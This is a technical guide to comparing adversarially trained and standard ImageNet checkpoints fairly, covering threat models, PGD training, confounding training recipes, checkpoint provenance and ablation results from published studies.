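# Comparing adversarially trained and standard ImageNet checkpoints fairly

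## What is being compared, and what a fair comparison holds fixed

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. Researchers commonly train and test classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories, such as goldfish. An attacker can often make an accurate classifier fail by altering a photograph so slightly that a person sees no change. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on adversarial examples, searching for new ones at every training step. The resulting model is harder to fool but generally labels fewer unaltered pictures correctly.

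To measure how adversarial training changes accuracy, people compare models that they can download. MadryLab's *robustness* software library offers a typical pair. Both models are ResNet-50s, a widely used design with about 25.6 million weights. The standard model, trained on unmodified images, labels 76.13% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 0.04% under an attack that may shift every colour value by up to 4 levels out of 255. The robust model, adversarially trained against changes of that same size, scores 62.42% on ordinary images and 33.58% under the attack.

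The percentage on unmodified images is the model's clean accuracy, and the percentage under attack is its robust accuracy. The adversarially trained checkpoint (the saved weights of one trained model) has 13.71 points less clean accuracy than the standard one and 33.54 points more robust accuracy. These differences may not come from adversarial training alone, because the two checkpoints have different origins. The standard one is the pre-trained model that ships with PyTorch, a general framework for building neural networks, while MadryLab released the robust one. The 13.71-point loss therefore also includes the effect of anything else that differed between the two training runs.

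### The size of a change

A ResNet-50 does not see the photograph as it was stored. According to PyTorch's *resnet50*, the reference page for the standard model, the software first shrinks the picture, cuts out a central square of 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the colour values so that they run from 0 to 1. With three colours per pixel, the image x becomes a list of 150,528 numbers. An attack adds a second list δ of the same length. Two measures of the size of δ are in common use:

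$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. A threat model names one of these norms and a perturbation limit ε, and the attacker may use any perturbation δ whose norm is at most ε. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so people write ℓ∞ limits as fractions of 255. At ε = 4/255, the attacker may change a value stored as 120 to anything between 116 and 124, and may change every other value in the image by up to 4 at the same time.

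A limit in one norm cannot be converted into an equivalent limit in the other. MadryLab also distributes a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 limit of 3.0. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, an ℓ2 change of 3.0 moves each value by only about 2/255. The same limit also lets an attacker turn three pixels from black to white, which the ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 forbids. An attack that moves every value by the full 4/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, twice the limit used to train the ℓ2 model. Saying that one model is "more robust" than another is therefore meaningless without specifying a norm and a limit.

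*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. Nobody can compute that exactly for a network of this size, so people run an attack and measure the share of images the network still labels correctly. That share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused more errors. MadryLab's 33.58% comes from a 20-step attack, and the figure drops to 33.38% with 100 steps. The leaderboard uses a stronger fixed set of attacks, AutoAttack, and sets the ImageNet ℓ∞ limit at 4/255.

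Croce and colleagues limit changes to the image to sizes small enough that the correct label should stay the same, so any change in the model's answer counts as a mistake. They grant that resistance to small ℓp changes is necessary but not sufficient for broader robustness. The threat model excludes attacks that rotate or tint the image.

### The two training objectives

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse:

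$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

Here y is the correct label, and the average runs over images and their labels (in practice, over the training set). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. They put a maximum inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

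S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. Each image now contributes the loss of its worst allowed version. If a developer could bring this loss close to zero, no allowed attack would succeed on more than a few images. With ε = 0, the two objectives are the same.

The inner maximum has no formula, so the developer searches for it by projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting from the image itself or from a random point within the limit, the search repeats one update:

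$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Suppose a colour value is stored as 120, the limit is 4 levels and the step size α is 2. The software computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value and keeps only the sign. If brightening this value raises the loss, the first step takes it to 122 and the next to 124. A third step in the same direction would give 126, which is outside the limit, so the projection Π puts it back at 124. In the ℓ∞ case, projection is just this trimming. In thu-ml's *Source code for ares.utils.adv*, part of another robustness library, a single line does it by clamping each difference from the original image to the range between −ε and +ε. The software also keeps every value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid picture.

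The weights stay fixed during the search. Once it ends, the developer feeds the altered image to the network with its correct label, computes the loss and changes the weights to reduce it, as in standard training. The developer then runs a new search for the next batch of images, because the changes that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

Adversarial training updates the weights using the altered image and ignores how the search arrived at it. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, supports this by showing that, under suitable smoothness conditions, the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case image. Real networks do not quite meet those conditions, and PGD may stop at a change that is bad but not the worst, so the case for the method is partly experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted the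 search from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found end points that lay far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other attacks using the same gradient information would not do much better. Their images came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are much smaller than ImageNet's, so the finding is encouraging for ImageNet but not conclusive.

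MadryLab's library searches for adversarial examples with 7 PGD steps by default, and each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. Including the pass for the weight update, adversarial training needs about eight passes per batch, compared with one for standard training.

### What adversarial training causes

People compare pairs of checkpoints like MadryLab's to answer three different questions. A researcher may want to know what adversarial training causes. A company may want to know which available checkpoint to use in its product. Someone who studies vision may ask whether robust models as a class have some further property, such as classifying pictures the way people do. Discussions of all three questions cite the same four percentages, but each question requires different controls.

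Confounders can bias the answer to the causal question. A confounder is a difference between the two models, other than the one under study, that could itself change the result. Suppose adversarial training alone lowers clean accuracy by 15 points, but the developer also trains the robust model for twice as many epochs (passes through the training images), which raises clean accuracy by 2 points. The measured gap is then 13 points, and a reader who attributes all of it to adversarial training underestimates how much that training lowers accuracy. The reader could not detect this error from the accuracy figures alone.

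MadryLab's pair may well contain this confounder. The standard checkpoint was trained for 90 epochs, with the learning rate cut tenfold every 30, according to PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021). For ImageNet, the robustness documentation's *robustness.defaults module* lists the same starting learning rate, momentum, weight decay and batch size, but 200 epochs, with a cut every 50. If MadryLab left the defaults alone, its robust model trained for more than twice as many epochs. But that is far from certain, because defaults don't record how a particular checkpoint was trained. MadryLab says only that it reused the hyperparameters of standard training and tuned nothing.

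In the same 2021 article, PyTorch's developers retrained the standard ResNet-50 with a new recipe, raising clean accuracy from 76.13% to 80.858% without changing the architecture or adding data. The largest single gain, 1.8 points, came when they extended training to 600 epochs, but they warn that this figure overstates the effect of longer training, because adding epochs to the old recipe would have improved accuracy much less. Both sets of weights are available under the name ResNet-50. The same MadryLab robust model trails the older set by 13.71 points and the newer set by 18.44.

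This worry applies much less to robust accuracy. A training schedule is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.04% to 33.58%, and the accuracy of MadryLab's standard ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 likewise falls to 0.00% under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. The pair is therefore decent evidence that adversarial training produces robustness, but rather poor evidence of exactly how much clean accuracy it loses.

The remedy is to compare a matched pair, meaning a robust and a standard model that share the same architecture, data and training recipe and differ only in adversarial training. Making one is simple given enough compute. The robustness documentation's *Training and evaluating networks via command line* describes robust training as the standard procedure with one switch changed from 0 to 1 and the attack settings supplied (the norm, ε, the step size and, optionally, the number of steps). Running the command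 both ways, with every other setting written out identically, produces a matched pair.

Even a matched pair is an imperfect comparison. A recipe that suits standard training may suit adversarial training badly, and MadryLab expects that tuning would add a few points to its robust accuracies. The pair therefore measures the effect of adversarial training under one recipe, which may differ from the effect when each model is trained with its own best recipe. When both models train for the same number of epochs, adversarial training also uses about eight times as much compute at the library's default, and no design can equalise both epochs and compute. Two runs of the same recipe never end at quite the same accuracy, so a single pair cannot distinguish a small effect from chance. PyTorch describes three to five runs per setting as the usual practice.

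### Which checkpoint to deploy, and what robust models share

A company choosing a model to deploy does not need a matched pair. It can only use checkpoints that exist, so the relevant comparison is with the best standard checkpoint available to it, even if that checkpoint is better because of its training recipe. Bunzel (2026) takes this view in *VanillaBench*, arguing that a buyer would decide differently about a robust model with 84% clean accuracy if choosing it meant giving up 10 points rather than 2. For the 30 ImageNet models on the RobustBench leaderboard, Bunzel computed the accuracy gap, which is the robust model's clean accuracy minus that of a named standard model. The mean gap was −17.88 points against the best standard model on record, −9.48 against the median one and −8.52 against a standard model of the same architecture.

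Bunzel goes too far in describing the comparison by architecture as isolating the effect of adversarial training. The reference values come from published papers and model collections, and Bunzel concedes elsewhere in the paper that they may reflect different recipes, preprocessing and evaluation protocols. A buyer can accept different recipes, since the recipe comes with the checkpoint, but differences in how the models were tested can produce a gap that would vanish on the buyer's own images. A comparison for deployment therefore requires that the models be tested the same way, but not that they be trained the same way.

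Claims about robust models as a class need many models, and preferably a standard counterpart for each. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that adversarial examples made with a robust model fool other models more often than examples made with a standard one. Its 36 networks include convolutional networks and vision transformers, all adversarially trained with the same protocol, so the robust models don't differ in training recipe. The comparison with standard models is reliable only to the extent that the standard models shared the rest of that recipe.

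*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses a more mixed group of models. Its four main models were all trained at ℓ∞ 4/255 with three-step PGD, but one of them, a ResNet-101, had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser from the other three, which trained for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation (random alterations to the training images). Another 17 models came from RobustBench. A few robust models that lack a property are enough to show that robustness does not guarantee it, however those models were trained. But the variety in training is a problem for any claim that robustness brings a property about, because the models that have the property may have it because of longer training or heavier augmentation.

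A comparison starts with the question, because that determines which differences matter. The researcher then picks the robust checkpoints, checks how their developers trained them and chooses the standard model to compare them with. The next step is to set the same test conditions for both models, with the same images prepared to the same size and the same norm and ε. The researcher then runs the attack and reports both accuracies with their uncertainty. Tests on shifted images, on transfer to new tasks and on agreement with people come last, and every training difference that the earlier steps didn't remove carries over into them.

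## Choosing checkpoints: what the public libraries supply

Most researchers download released checkpoints rather than train both models themselves, because adversarial training on ImageNet takes several times as much compute as standard training. Their choice of library often determines which standard model they compare with the adversarially trained one.

Adversarially trained ImageNet checkpoints go back to 2017. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained an Inception v3 network on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. To reduce computation, they made each adversarial image with one large gradient step instead of many small ones. The models resisted one-step attacks but had little protection against multi-step attacks. Later that year, in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues added adversarial images made on other networks,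 which made their Inception models harder to fool with adversarial images from an unfamiliar model. An attacker with access to the weights could still defeat them. Copies of these Inception models are still in circulation, but they are not equivalent to the PGD-trained models that came later.

MadryLab released PGD-trained ResNet-50s in 2019. Around the same time, two groups published ResNet-50s trained with versions of the method that need less computation. Shafahi and colleagues (*Adversarial Training for Free!*, 2019) used each gradient computation to update both the image and the weights. Wong, Rice and Kolter (*Fast Is Better than Free*, 2020) returned to a single step but started it from a random point. RobustBench held five ImageNet checkpoints for the ℓ∞ threat model when Croce and colleagues described it, and version 1.1.1 of the package lists 30, including one standard model.

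### Libraries that borrow their standard model

MadryLab's library includes three robust ImageNet ResNet-50s, one trained at an ℓ2 limit of 3.0 and two at ℓ∞ limits of 4/255 and 8/255. PyTorch's pre-trained ResNet-50 is the ε = 0 reference for all three. The accuracy gap from the reference is 18.23 points for the ℓ2 model, 13.71 for the 4/255 model and 28.22 for the 8/255 model.

The model trained at 8/255 is a poor choice for someone who only cares about attacks up to 4/255. Under MadryLab's 20-step attack at 4/255, it scores 33.06%, slightly below the 33.58% of the model trained at 4/255, and its clean accuracy is 14.51 points lower. It does better only under larger attacks. At 8/255, it scores 19.63%, while the 4/255 model scores 13.13%.

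MadryLab adversarially trained its models with the hyperparameters of standard training, but the library's default settings have changed over time. According to MadryLab's *CHANGELOG*, the default length of ImageNet training was 350 epochs until version 1.1 cut it to 200. The default augmentation, as described in MadryLab's *robustness.data_augmentation module*, combines random crops and flips with random changes of colour and lighting. Since MadryLab may not have used the defaults, a user who wants to train a matching standard model has to guess which settings to copy.

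*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a newer toolkit, led by researchers at Alibaba, with more than 20 released models. Its adversarially trained models range from ResNets to vision transformers, and the developers test them at ℓ∞ 4/255. The strongest in their results is a transformer called Swin-B, with 75.05% clean accuracy and 47.42% robust accuracy. The toolkit also covers methods for noisy, blurred or stylised images, so some of the models its developers call robust have had no adversarial training.

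Mao and colleagues base their methods on two training recipes. Convolutional networks train for 90 epochs in batches of 256, with only crops and flips as augmentation. Transformers train for 300 epochs in batches of 1,024, with a different optimiser and much heavier augmentation. It is therefore reasonable to compare two of their robust convolutional networks, but a robust ResNet-50 and a robust transformer differ in recipe as well as architecture. When they compare a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one, they take the standard model's weights from torchvision, PyTorch's image library. Their own convolutional recipe has the same number of epochs as PyTorch's, but it uses Nesterov momentum and four times the weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small).

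ARES, a library from the thu-ml group at Tsinghua University, poses a similar problem. According to thu-ml's *robust training*, the guide to its training code, users build their classifiers with timm, a popular collection of image models, and can apply heavy augmentation during adversarial training. The obvious standard counterpart is timm's own ordinarily trained checkpoint of the same architecture, but the timm developers may have trained it quite differently from the robust model. The group's robust models from a 2023 benchmark study by Liu and colleagues are also available through RobustBench. They are two sizes of Swin and two of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, with clean accuracies between 76.02% and 78.92%.

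### A series trained with one recipe

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues avoided the problem by training both the standard and the robust models. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) tested whether robust models make better starting points for new tasks, and found that they often do. The comparison required many models that differed in little except ε, so they trained four networks of the ResNet family at ε = 0 and at nine ℓ2 limits from 0.01 to 5. They also trained three of the four at five ℓ∞ limits, and six other architectures at ε = 0 and at an ℓ2 limit of 3.

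Every model started from random weights and followed one recipe. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusted the weights after each batch of 512 images, with momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0001. Training lasted 90 epochs, with a learning rate that began at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 epochs. Standard training minimised the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Robust training used adversarial examples, each found with three PGD steps of size 2ε/3. Together, the steps cover a distance of 2ε, enough to move a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Using three steps also reduces computation, to about four passes per batch from the eight that MadryLab's default of seven steps requires.

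The ResNet-50s trained against ℓ2 changes have these clean accuracies:

| ε-train (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy (%) | Points below the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 75.80 | – |
| 0.01 | 75.68 | 0.12 |
| 0.03 | 75.76 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 75.59 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 74.78 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 | 74.14 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 73.16 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 70.43 | 5.37 |
| 3 | 62.83 | 12.97 |
| 5 | 56.13 | 19.67 |

The same standard model also serves as the reference for the ℓ∞ series:

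| ε-train (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy (%) | Points below the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 75.80 | – |
| 0.5/255 | 73.73 | 2.07 |
| 1/255 | 72.05 | 3.75 |
| 2/255 | 69.10 | 6.70 |
| 4/255 | 63.86 | 11.94 |
| 8/255 | 54.53 | 21.27 |

The ℓ2 model at ε = 3 scores 12.97 points below the standard model, but comparing only these two checkpoints reveals little about the cause. Adversarial training adds a search for altered images to every training step and allows those images to differ from the originals by up to ε, and either change could lower the score. The model at ε = 0.01 was trained with the same search and lost only 0.12 points, so nearly all of the loss at ε = 3 must come from the size of the allowed changes rather than from the search.

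The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training also grows steadily with the limit ε, so no single figure describes it. In the ℓ∞ series, doubling ε from 1/255 to 2/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.95 points. Doubling it again to 4/255 lowers accuracy by another 5.24 points, and going to 8/255 lowers it by another 9.33. A researcher with only one pair of checkpoints, at 4/255, could not tell whether halving ε would recover half the lost accuracy or much less.

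The results at small values of ε give a rough idea of how much to trust small differences in accuracy. Between ε = 0 and ε = 0.05, the ResNet-50's accuracy falls, rises and falls again, by 0.2 points or less each time, which looks like ordinary variation between training runs. The Wide ResNet-50-2, which has wider layers, is more accurate at ε = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 than with standard training, by up to 0.29 points (77.26% against 76.97%). That advantage may be real or due to chance. Someone who compared only those two checkpoints might conclude that adversarial training improves clean accuracy, although the same network drops to 66.90% at ε = 3.

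A series is also less sensitive to a badly matched standard model. If PyTorch's ResNet-50, at 76.13%, replaced the series' own standard model, every gap in the two tables would grow by 0.33 points, but the differences between the robust models would not change. A series still shares two weaknesses with a single matched pair. Each setting has only one training run, and some of the decline at large limits may come from a recipe that suits small ones better.

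### One standard model for a whole leaderboard

For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues collect checkpoints from researchers who published the methods and run AutoAttack on a fixed random sample of 5,000 ImageNet validation images. To make a standard attack likely to be reliable, they accept only models that have useful gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. The ImageNet leaderboards cover ℓ∞ at 4/255 and common corruptions such as blur and noise, but not ℓ2, so the ℓ2 models from MadryLab and from Salman and colleagues have no common test there.

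The ImageNet ℓ∞ table has only one standard model, a ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues include it to show what happens without a defence. It works well for that, but it is a poor baseline for clean accuracy because only three of the 29 robust entries are ResNet-50s. Ten of the 29 have higher clean accuracy than the standard model. Liu and colleagues' largest Swin, for example, is 2.40 points higher, much more likely because it is a larger and newer network than because it was adversarially trained.

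Some entries are also unsuitable for studying what adversarial training does to a single network, though their methods are legitimate ways to build a robust classifier. MixedNUTS, which has the highest clean accuracy in the table (81.48%), combines the outputs of two networks. The MeanSparse entries modify robust models after training.

The newest ImageNet entries in version 1.1.1 of the RobustBench package date from 2024. The leaderboard on the project's website lists somewhat more models than the package, because some authors keep their checkpoints private and Croce and colleagues have not yet added others. Anyone who uses the package for a comparison should therefore give its version number instead of referring to "the RobustBench models".

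### Same description, different model

The description "ResNet-50, adversarially trained, ℓ2, ε = 3" fits two checkpoints, one from MadryLab with 57.90% clean accuracy and one from Salman and colleagues with 62.83%. Both sources also supply a ResNet-50 trained at ℓ∞, ε = 4/255, with clean accuracies of 62.42% (MadryLab) and 63.86% (Salman and colleagues). The two releases are easy to confuse because Engstrom, Ilyas and Salman worked on both, and MadryLab lists the code for Salman and colleagues' 2020 study among the projects that use its library.

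The ℓ2 discrepancy is large enough to change a conclusion. At ε = 3, the accuracy gap is 18.23 points for MadryLab's pair and 12.97 for the pair from Salman and colleagues. The robust models account for 4.93 points of this 5.26-point difference and the standard models for 0.33, so choosing a better standard model would hardly reduce the difference.

For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues tested both ℓ∞ models on the same images with the same attack, so their results help show whether the difference between the models is real. MadryLab's model scores 62.56% clean and 29.22% robust accuracy, and the model from Salman and colleagues scores 64.02% and 34.96%. The difference in clean accuracy is almost the same as in the developers' own figures, so it did not come from how each group tested its model. The difference in robust accuracy is much larger, at 5.74 points.

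The documented facts about training suggest some explanations:

| | MadryLab | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | not stated | random |
| Epochs | not stated; default 200, earlier 350 | 90 |
| Batch size | not stated; default 256 | 512 |
| PGD steps in training | not stated; default 7 | 3 |
| PGD step size | not stated; no default | 2ε/3 |

The number of attack steps could account for part of the ℓ2 discrepancy. A search with fewer steps tends to find weaker adversarial examples, and training on weaker examples should raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. But this explanation doesn't fit the ℓ∞ models, where the model trained with three steps is better on both measures.

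Training length is a more plausible explanation for the ℓ∞ result. Adversarially trained networks can overfit, losing robust accuracy on new images while still improving on the training set, and Croce and colleagues list early stopping among the refinements behind the best leaderboard entries. If MadryLab trained for 200 or 350 epochs and released the final weights, its model may have overfit. According to the robustness documentation, the library saves both the best and the last checkpoint by default, but MadryLab does not state which one it published. It may equally have trained for 90 epochs, in which case training length would not explain the result.

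According to the version history, version 1.2 introduced a better random start for ℓ2 attacks. This might help explain why the ℓ2 models differ by more than the ℓ∞ ones, although random starts are off by default. Version 1.2 also added "New ImageNet models", but MadryLab does not specify whether that means new weights or only support for more architectures. A researcher who downloads the ResNet-50 now therefore cannot be sure from the documentation that it is the same file others tested in 2019.

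Other libraries have further versions of the same model. At ℓ∞ 4/255 under AutoAttack, the ResNet-50 from Wong, Rice and Kolter has 55.62% clean and 26.24% robust accuracy, the one from Shafahi and colleagues has 59.96% and 28.58%, and the one from Mao and colleagues has 65.1% and 34.9%. Swin-B varies even more, with robust accuracies on RobustBench from 38.30% to 56.16%. Labels in published tables can also be confusing. Mao and colleagues list a ResNet-50 with 64.02% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy, and give its training framework as "Robustness". The label may well be accurate, but the figures are for the checkpoint from Salman and colleagues, and a reader could easily take them for MadryLab's.

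### Checking that the file is the right one

Documentation is not always updated when a repository moves. Salman and colleagues published their code and models in a Microsoft repository on GitHub. On Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, the user BenjoCowley reported in *Link to code is broken* that the address no longer worked. The checkpoints are still available on Hugging Face in Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), where Salman's account uploaded them in July 2023 under the permissive MIT licence. RobustBench stores its copies on Google Drive, and Croce and colleagues recommend installing the latest code from GitHub if automatic downloads fail. Most RobustBench models have an MIT licence, but some authors forbid commercial use.

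When the same checkpoint is available from several places, researchers can compare hashes to check whether they used identical files. A hash is a short string computed from every byte of a file, so changing even one weight produces a different string. Madry Lab's page for *resnet50_l2_eps0.ckpt*, the standard ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues, gives a SHA-256 hash that begins with 72d4a995. A matching hash doesn't show how the developers trained the model.

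A checkpoint file sometimes contains training details that the documentation omits. This one is 205 megabytes, about twice what 25.6 million weights need at four bytes each. The extra space would fit the optimiser's momentum, which takes one more number per weight. PyTorch normally saves the optimiser's settings, such as the weight decay, along with its momentum, so opening the file may reveal them. From version 1.2 onwards, MadryLab's library also writes the model's accuracies into the file. It is safer to open unfamiliar checkpoints on an isolated machine, because the usual Python formats can run code as they load.

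Software versions can affect whether a checkpoint loads and can slightly change its measured accuracy. MadryLab saved its files with PyTorch 1.1.0, and the last entry in its library's version history lists support for PyTorch 1.7 as preliminary, so a current installation may need fixes to load them. Croce and colleagues found that changing the version of PyTorch or torchvision could move a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images out of 5,000. They suspect small differences in how the software resizes images. Their standard ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy in the ℓ∞ table and 76.72% in the corruption table, so results can differ by 0.2 points even within one project.

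Wrappers cause much larger errors. A wrapper is code around a network that prepares its input or changes its output. PyTorch's ResNet-50 takes normalised colours, which for red means subtracting 0.485 from each value and dividing by 0.229. Some checkpoints leave this to the user, but many RobustBench models do it internally and take values between 0 and 1. If the user normalises an image and the wrapper normalises it again, a red value of 0.6 becomes 0.50 and then 0.075. The network still returns a label for every picture, with no error message, but its accuracy falls for a reason unrelated to training.

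The simplest safeguard is to measure clean accuracy before running any attack. A result within a few tenths of a percentage point of the published figure suggests that the weights and preprocessing are right. If the result is several points off, the researcher should check the setup for a fault before drawing conclusions about the model.

### What to record about each checkpoint

A reader can repeat a comparison only if the researcher identifies both models completely. For the standard model as well as the robust one, the record should contain:

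- the file name, the address and date of the download, the licence and the full SHA-256 hash
- the library that loaded the file, with its version and those of PyTorch and torchvision
- the architecture, the input size and whether the wrapper normalises the image
- the norm, ε-train, and the number and size of the attack steps used in training
- the starting weights, training data, augmentation, optimiser, batch size and number of epochs
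- the published clean accuracy, the set of images behind it and the researcher's own measurement
- any later change to the trained network, such as pruning or combination with another model

If the developers have not published a setting, the entry should be "unknown", even if the library has a default. For MadryLab's ResNet-50 at ℓ∞ 4/255, the entries for starting weights, augmentation, number of epochs and the attack used in training should therefore be "unknown".

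## Finding the training differences that distort a comparison

With a record for each checkpoint, a researcher can compare the two records entry by entry. Downloaded checkpoints usually differ in some entries, but some of these differences are harmless. An advantage that only the robust model had makes adversarial training look less harmful to performance than it is, and one that only the standard model had makes it look more harmful.

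The best evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers change one part of a training recipe and retrain the model. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports a detailed ablation, part of a project that used around 20,000 GPU-hours in total.

### How far the recipe can move a robust model

Singh and colleagues trained three architectures of similar size, with 22 to 29 million weights. ConvNeXt-T is a small, modern convolutional network. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which cuts the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and relates them through attention. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S handles patches as a transformer does, but uses convolutions instead of attention. They also trained each architecture with a convolutional stem, in which a few small, overlapping filters replace the first layer, which reads the image in separate patches.

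All the models had adversarial training at ℓ∞ 4/255 with two attack steps. In the first version, the weights were random at the start, the only augmentation was random cropping and training lasted 50 epochs. Singh and colleagues then made three changes, keeping each one when they added the next. They started from a standard model already trained on ImageNet, added heavy augmentation, and extended training to 300 epochs. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent:

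| Architecture | Random start, 50 epochs | Standard model as start | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0 / 37.1 | 69.4 / 41.6 | 71.0 / 46.5 | 72.4 / 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 64.2 / 37.6 | 69.1 / 42.2 | 69.1 / 47.5 | 72.7 / 49.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5 / 31.7 | 68.0 / 38.9 | 64.5 / 38.5 | 69.0 / 44.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 62.1 / 33.5 | 69.5 / 41.8 | 69.5 / 42.1 | 70.2 / 45.9 |
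| ViT-S | 61.5 / 31.8 | 66.8 / 39.1 | 65.2 / 39.2 | 69.2 / 44.0 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 62.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 44.3 | 69.9 / 44.0 | 72.5 / 48.1 |

Between the first column and the last, clean accuracy rises by 7.7 to 9.7 points and robust accuracy by 11.5 to 13.7, although the threat model and the attack used in training stay the same. Adversarial training at 4/255 lowered the clean accuracy of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 by 11.94 points. The architectures differ, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but a mismatched recipe can produce an error nearly as large as the effect under study. If both were compared with the same standard model, the first ConvNeXt-T in the table would show a clean accuracy gap 8.4 points larger than the last.

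The table gives one result per setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. The size of each effect also depends on the changes made before it. The third step may include more than augmentation, because Singh and colleagues list label smoothing and weight averaging with the heavy augmentation in one place and among their general settings in another.

### Starting weights

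Starting adversarial training from a trained standard model helped all six networks, raising clean accuracy by 4.9 to 8.4 points and robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9. The starting models had trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, so extra data cannot explain the gains. Adversarial training from random weights is difficult and sometimes fails completely. Singh and colleagues argue that a model that already classifies ordinary images well gets through the early stages of this training more easily.

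The "50 epochs" in the second column don't include the training that produced the starting weights. Most of those weights came from timm, whose developers had generally used heavy augmentation. No pretrained weights existed for the versions with a convolutional stem, so Singh and colleagues combined timm's weights with a randomly initialized stem and trained the model on clean images for another 100 epochs. A standard model that matches one of these robust models would start from the same weights and train on clean images for another 50 epochs, rather than train for 50 epochs from random weights.

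Singh and colleagues found that starting from weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the much larger collection from which the usual thousand categories come, made little further difference. Robust accuracy changed by +0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T after 50 epochs, −0.3 for ConvNeXt-T after 300, and −0.4 for the larger ViT-B after 50. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. Standard models usually gain considerably from pre-training on ImageNet-21k, so giving both models the same extra data may help the standard one more and widen the gap between them.

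### Augmentation and training length

The heavy augmentation combined four methods. RandAugment applies random distortions, MixUp blends two pictures and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one picture into another, and random erasing blanks out part of a picture. Together they raised the robust accuracy of the two ConvNeXt-T networks by 4.9 and 5.3 points. For the other four networks, robust accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.3 points. Clean accuracy rose for one network, stayed the same for two and fell for three, by as much as 3.5 points.

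Heavy augmentation can therefore help or hurt, depending on other parts of the recipe. When Singh and colleagues tried it on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights, training failed. The Isotropic ConvNeXt and the ViT needed more epochs to benefit from it. The effect can also depend on the attack used to test the network. On the ordinary ConvNeXt-T, heavy augmentation raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by 4.9 points but lowered it from 42.4% to 38.1% under an ℓ2 attack with a limit of 2.

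Increasing training from 50 to 300 epochs had a more consistent effect, raising clean accuracy by 0.7 to 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 to 5.7. Standard models also gain from longer training, though not equally. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, on ordinary images. After 100 epochs with nearly the same recipe, the ResNet reached 76.3% clean accuracy and the transformer 76.8%. After 300 epochs, with some additional regularisation, they reached 78.1% and 79.9%, so the gap grew from 0.5 to 1.8 points. Two models that look evenly matched at one training length may differ at another.

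More epochs can also do harm. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, found that the loss oscillated during large-scale adversarial training on ImageNet, which led to overfitting that they had to counteract. The gains from 300 epochs in Singh and colleagues' experiments may therefore not carry over to a recipe that doesn't counteract overfitting.

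### Optimiser, smoothing, averaging and normalisation

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and the schedule sets how the learning rate falls during training. For a ResNet-50 with standard training, Bai, Mei and colleagues found that replacing sudden drops in the learning rate with a smooth decline raised clean accuracy from 76.9% to 77.4%. Then replacing SGD with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, lowered it to 76.4%. In adversarial training, AdamW made the ResNet-50 collapse. Most transformer recipes use AdamW, so training a ResNet and a transformer with the same optimiser may still favour one of them.

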